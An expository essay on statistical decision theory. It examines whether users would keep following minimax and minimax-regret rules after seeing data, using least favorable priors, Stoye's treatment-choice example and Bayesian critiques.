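### Keeping to the rule after seeing the data

Lim and Park ask whether a user would still want to follow a minimax rule after seeing the data. A Bayesian with one prior would always still want to follow the rule that was optimal under that prior, but it isn't obvious what the question means for a minimax user. The minimax criterion allows every prior, and if every state could have produced the data, updating all of these priors gives back the set of all priors, as if the user had learned nothing.

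Their solution is to update the least favorable prior on the data. They prove that the action a minimax rule prescribes is optimal under the updated prior, except possibly for data that have probability zero under the original prior. If the prescribed actions weren't optimal for some set of data with positive probability, switching to better actions for those data would lower the average risk under the original prior. That is impossible because the minimax rule is already a Bayes rule for that prior.

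For example, in the original two-state problem with a signal, the least favorable prior is (1/4, 3/4). If the signal indicates state 1, the updated probability of state 1 is 1/2, so A and B tie and the minimax rule may randomize between them. If the signal indicates state 2, the updated probability of state 1 is 1/10, and the rule selects B.

Lim and Park's main example comes from Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009). Each of 1,100 people receives one of two treatments, chosen by a fair coin flip, and each outcome is a success or a failure. The minimax-regret rule picks the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures.

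| Treatment | People | Successes | Success rate | Successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 550 | 0.55 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 98 |

The rule picks the first treatment, even though the second has a success rate 0.44 higher, with a standard error of only 0.019.

We can see why this rule is minimax by counting each success with the second treatment and each failure with the first as a vote for the second treatment. Because a coin toss assigns each person's treatment, each vote goes to the second treatment with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the true difference in success rates. The rule follows the majority, so its expected regret depends only on the size of D. Regret is low if D is near zero, because choosing the worse treatment then does little harm, and if D is large, because the rule then rarely chooses the worse treatment. With 1,100 people, regret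 is highest when D is about 0.023 in size.

Since a least favorable prior puts weight only where the minimax rule does worst, every such prior assigns probability 1 to the success rates differing by about 0.023, and no data can change that. The prior in Stoye's proof allows only success rates of about 0.511 and 0.489, in either order. Updated on the data in the table, it gives the first treatment a 52 percent chance of being better.

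The example is extreme, since a fair coin would practically never assign 1,000 of 1,100 people to one treatment. Lim and Park therefore also look at a real experiment in Saudi Arabia. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then recorded whether each man signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men did so, compared with 1 of 16 uninformed men. A one-sided test favors giving the information (p = 0.041). But when success is rare, the treatment given to more people also collects more failures. The surpluses here are −16 for informing and −14 for not informing, so the minimax-regret rule withholds the information.

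They found 18 subgroups in which the rule withheld the information although a one-sided test at the 10 percent level favored providing it. Only two of these tests were significant at the 5 percent level. The subgroups came from a search through many overlapping combinations of characteristics, so they show that the conflict can occur in practice but not how often it does.

### Regret and loss

These examples use regret, but Lim and Park's result also covers loss. Regret is a rule's risk in each state minus a benchmark that doesn't depend on the rule. Under any fixed prior, subtracting the benchmark changes every rule's average risk by the same amount, so regret and loss give the same Bayes rules.

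The benchmark affects which priors are least favorable. In the two-state problem with a signal, (1/4, 3/4) is the only least favorable prior for loss. For regret, any prior that gives state 1 a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 is least favorable, and the minimax rule follows the signal.

Using loss would not help in the treatment example. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the worst case for every rule is that both treatments always fail, so every rule is minimax, including one that ignores the data. The least favorable prior puts probability 1 on both treatments always failing, so Bayes' rule can't update it once somebody succeeds.

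*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that in a large class of treatment problems, a user who maximizes worst-case welfare can do no better than to ignore all the data. Leonard Savage made a similar complaint in 1951, calling the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic" because in some cases no amount of relevant evidence would change what its user does (quoted in slides from cemmap, a research center in London). He didn't think this was true of minimax regret.

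### Two studies and a target population

In Lim and Park's other example, a user decides whether to introduce a policy and has estimates of its effect from two other populations, each with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the first population by up to 2 and from the effect in the second by up to 1. The minimax-regret rule uses only the second estimate. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, it rejects the policy.

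Every least favorable prior puts all its probability on an effect of 1.13 or −1.13 in the target population. Lim and Park point out that the true effect in the first population could then be at most 3.13, so an estimate of 5 would be nearly two standard errors too high. The mismatch is larger than that, because for the rule to ignore the first study, the prior has to make that study uninformative. The effect in the first population must therefore have the same distribution whether the target effect is positive or negative. This is possible only if the effect in the first population lies between −0.87 and 0.87, more than four standard errors below the estimate.

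### Criteria that anticipate the data

Lim and Park propose criteria under which following the best plan is still best after the data arrive. The user states how likely each data set is, but doesn't need a prior over the states. For each data set, the user specifies a set of distributions over the states to guard against. A plan's score is its worst-case loss or regret given each data set, averaged over the data sets. This resembles the conditional version of the Gamma-minimax criterion, except that the user already applies it when making the plan. If the user can choose an action separately for each data set, the probabilities of the data sets don't affect the choice.

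One option, already proposed by Charles Manski, is to guard against every state in a confidence region. In the treatment example, minimizing worst-case regret over an interval centered on the estimated difference means picking the treatment with the higher success rate. In the two-study example, the 95 percent intervals, widened by the allowed differences, run from 1.04 to 8.96 and from −3.01 to 2.91. They overlap only between 1.04 and 2.91, so the user introduces the policy.

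The user then no longer minimizes the worst-case regret over all states. In the treatment example, the increase in worst-case regret may be small. Stoye reports that comparing success rates approximates the minimax-regret rule well in many cases, though not in small samples or with certain sample designs.

### Whether the user has to defend the prior

Bayesians such as James Berger hold that a user should inspect the prior implied by a minimax rule and reject the rule if the prior is absurd. Someone who follows Stoye's rule acts as if they were certain that the success rates differ by 0.023. If nobody would defend that belief after seeing rates of 0.55 and 0.99, it is hard to see why anyone should act on it.

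Defenders of worst-case methods reply that the prior is only a by-product of a guarantee. Wald's minimax user has no known prior, so it would be strange to hold that user to one. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, a set of lecture notes adapted from work by Philip Stark, points out that a user can adopt a Bayes estimator without believing its prior, because the estimator's performance can be measured without reference to the prior. Stoye's rule has an expected regret of at most about 0.005 whatever the success rates are, and this bound holds whether or not anyone believes in a difference of 0.023.

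In *Constraints versus Priors*, Stark also objects to replacing a constraint with a prior the analyst chooses, because even supposedly uninformative priors can add a lot of information. For instance, a uniform prior on a ball in 100 dimensions puts more than 99 percent of its probability in the outermost 5 percent of the radius, although the constraint is only that the point lies somewhere in the ball.

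The lecture notes suggest comparing a prior's lowest average risk with the minimax risk. For a normal mean between −1 and 1, the minimax risk is 0.45, but the lowest average risk under a uniform prior is at most 0.25, so the uniform prior makes the problem look much easier than the constraint alone does. Under a least favorable prior the two risks are equal, so by this measure the prior adds nothing to the constraint. As a belief, however, it is far more extreme than the uniform prior, because it rules out every mean except −1 and 1.

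The defenders are right about the guarantee, but it covers an average over all the data the user might have seen, so it doesn't justify every action the rule prescribes. If the true success rates were 0.55 and 0.99, Stoye's rule would almost always pick the second treatment. It would fail only after assignments so rare that they hardly affect the average. A user could therefore depart from the rule in those cases and barely weaken the guarantee.

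The Bayesian test has problems too, because a rule can be Bayes for more than one prior. Stoye's rule is also Bayes for a prior under which the success rates are 0.72 and 0.28, in either order. The difference between these rates is 0.44, exactly as observed, but the prior still fits the data badly because its rates add up to 1 and the observed rates add up to 1.54. A fairer test is whether any plausible prior would support the action, and in this example it is hard to think of one.

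A reasonable prior also doesn't make a rule safe, as action A showed in the original two-state problem. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave a treatment's effect uncertain enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. Each is a Bayes rule for every least favorable prior, so inspecting the prior can't help the user choose among them.

A third view is that the real subjective choices are the loss and the set of possibilities to guard against. Wald called the set of possible distributions "a datum of the decision problem", but somebody has to supply it. According to the lecture notes, Bayesians and frequentists alike tend to make up their models and assume constraints far stricter than the science supports. In the two-study example, the user ignored the first study on the assumption that it could be off by 2 and the second by only 1. If the limit were 1 for both,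 there would be no reason to prefer either study.

This view rightly places responsibility on the user's choices, since the least favorable prior is calculated from them. But the consequences of those choices are hard to foresee, and examining the prior can reveal them. Under every least favorable prior in the two-study example, the second study is off by the full amount allowed. A user who finds that implausible has information that the limits don't include, and could use it to restrict the set of priors, as in the Gamma-minimax approach.

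### Other priors that depend on the experiment

Bayesians can't object to a prior merely because it depends on the experiment, since many of them use priors that do. Suppose a coin with probability p of heads lands heads 3 times in 12 tosses. If the user had planned to toss it 12 times, Jeffreys's prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the posterior mean of p is 0.27. If the user had planned to stop at the third head, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to p⁻¹(1 − p)⁻¹ᐟ², and the same tosses give a posterior mean of 0.24. Berger himself helped develop reference priors, which also depend on the experiment. *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood* argues that people often can't make sense of a prior without the model for the data.

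This reply shows that a prior can depend on the experiment and still serve as a belief, but it doesn't justify treating the prior in Stoye's problem as one. Jeffreys's prior for a coin is the same for any fixed number of tosses, and it doesn't depend on the loss. It also gives positive density to every bias between 0 and 1, so data can correct it. With a separate Jeffreys prior for each success rate, the data from the 1,100 people would leave practically no doubt that the second treatment is better. Data can't correct a least favorable prior in this way if the prior allows only a few states.
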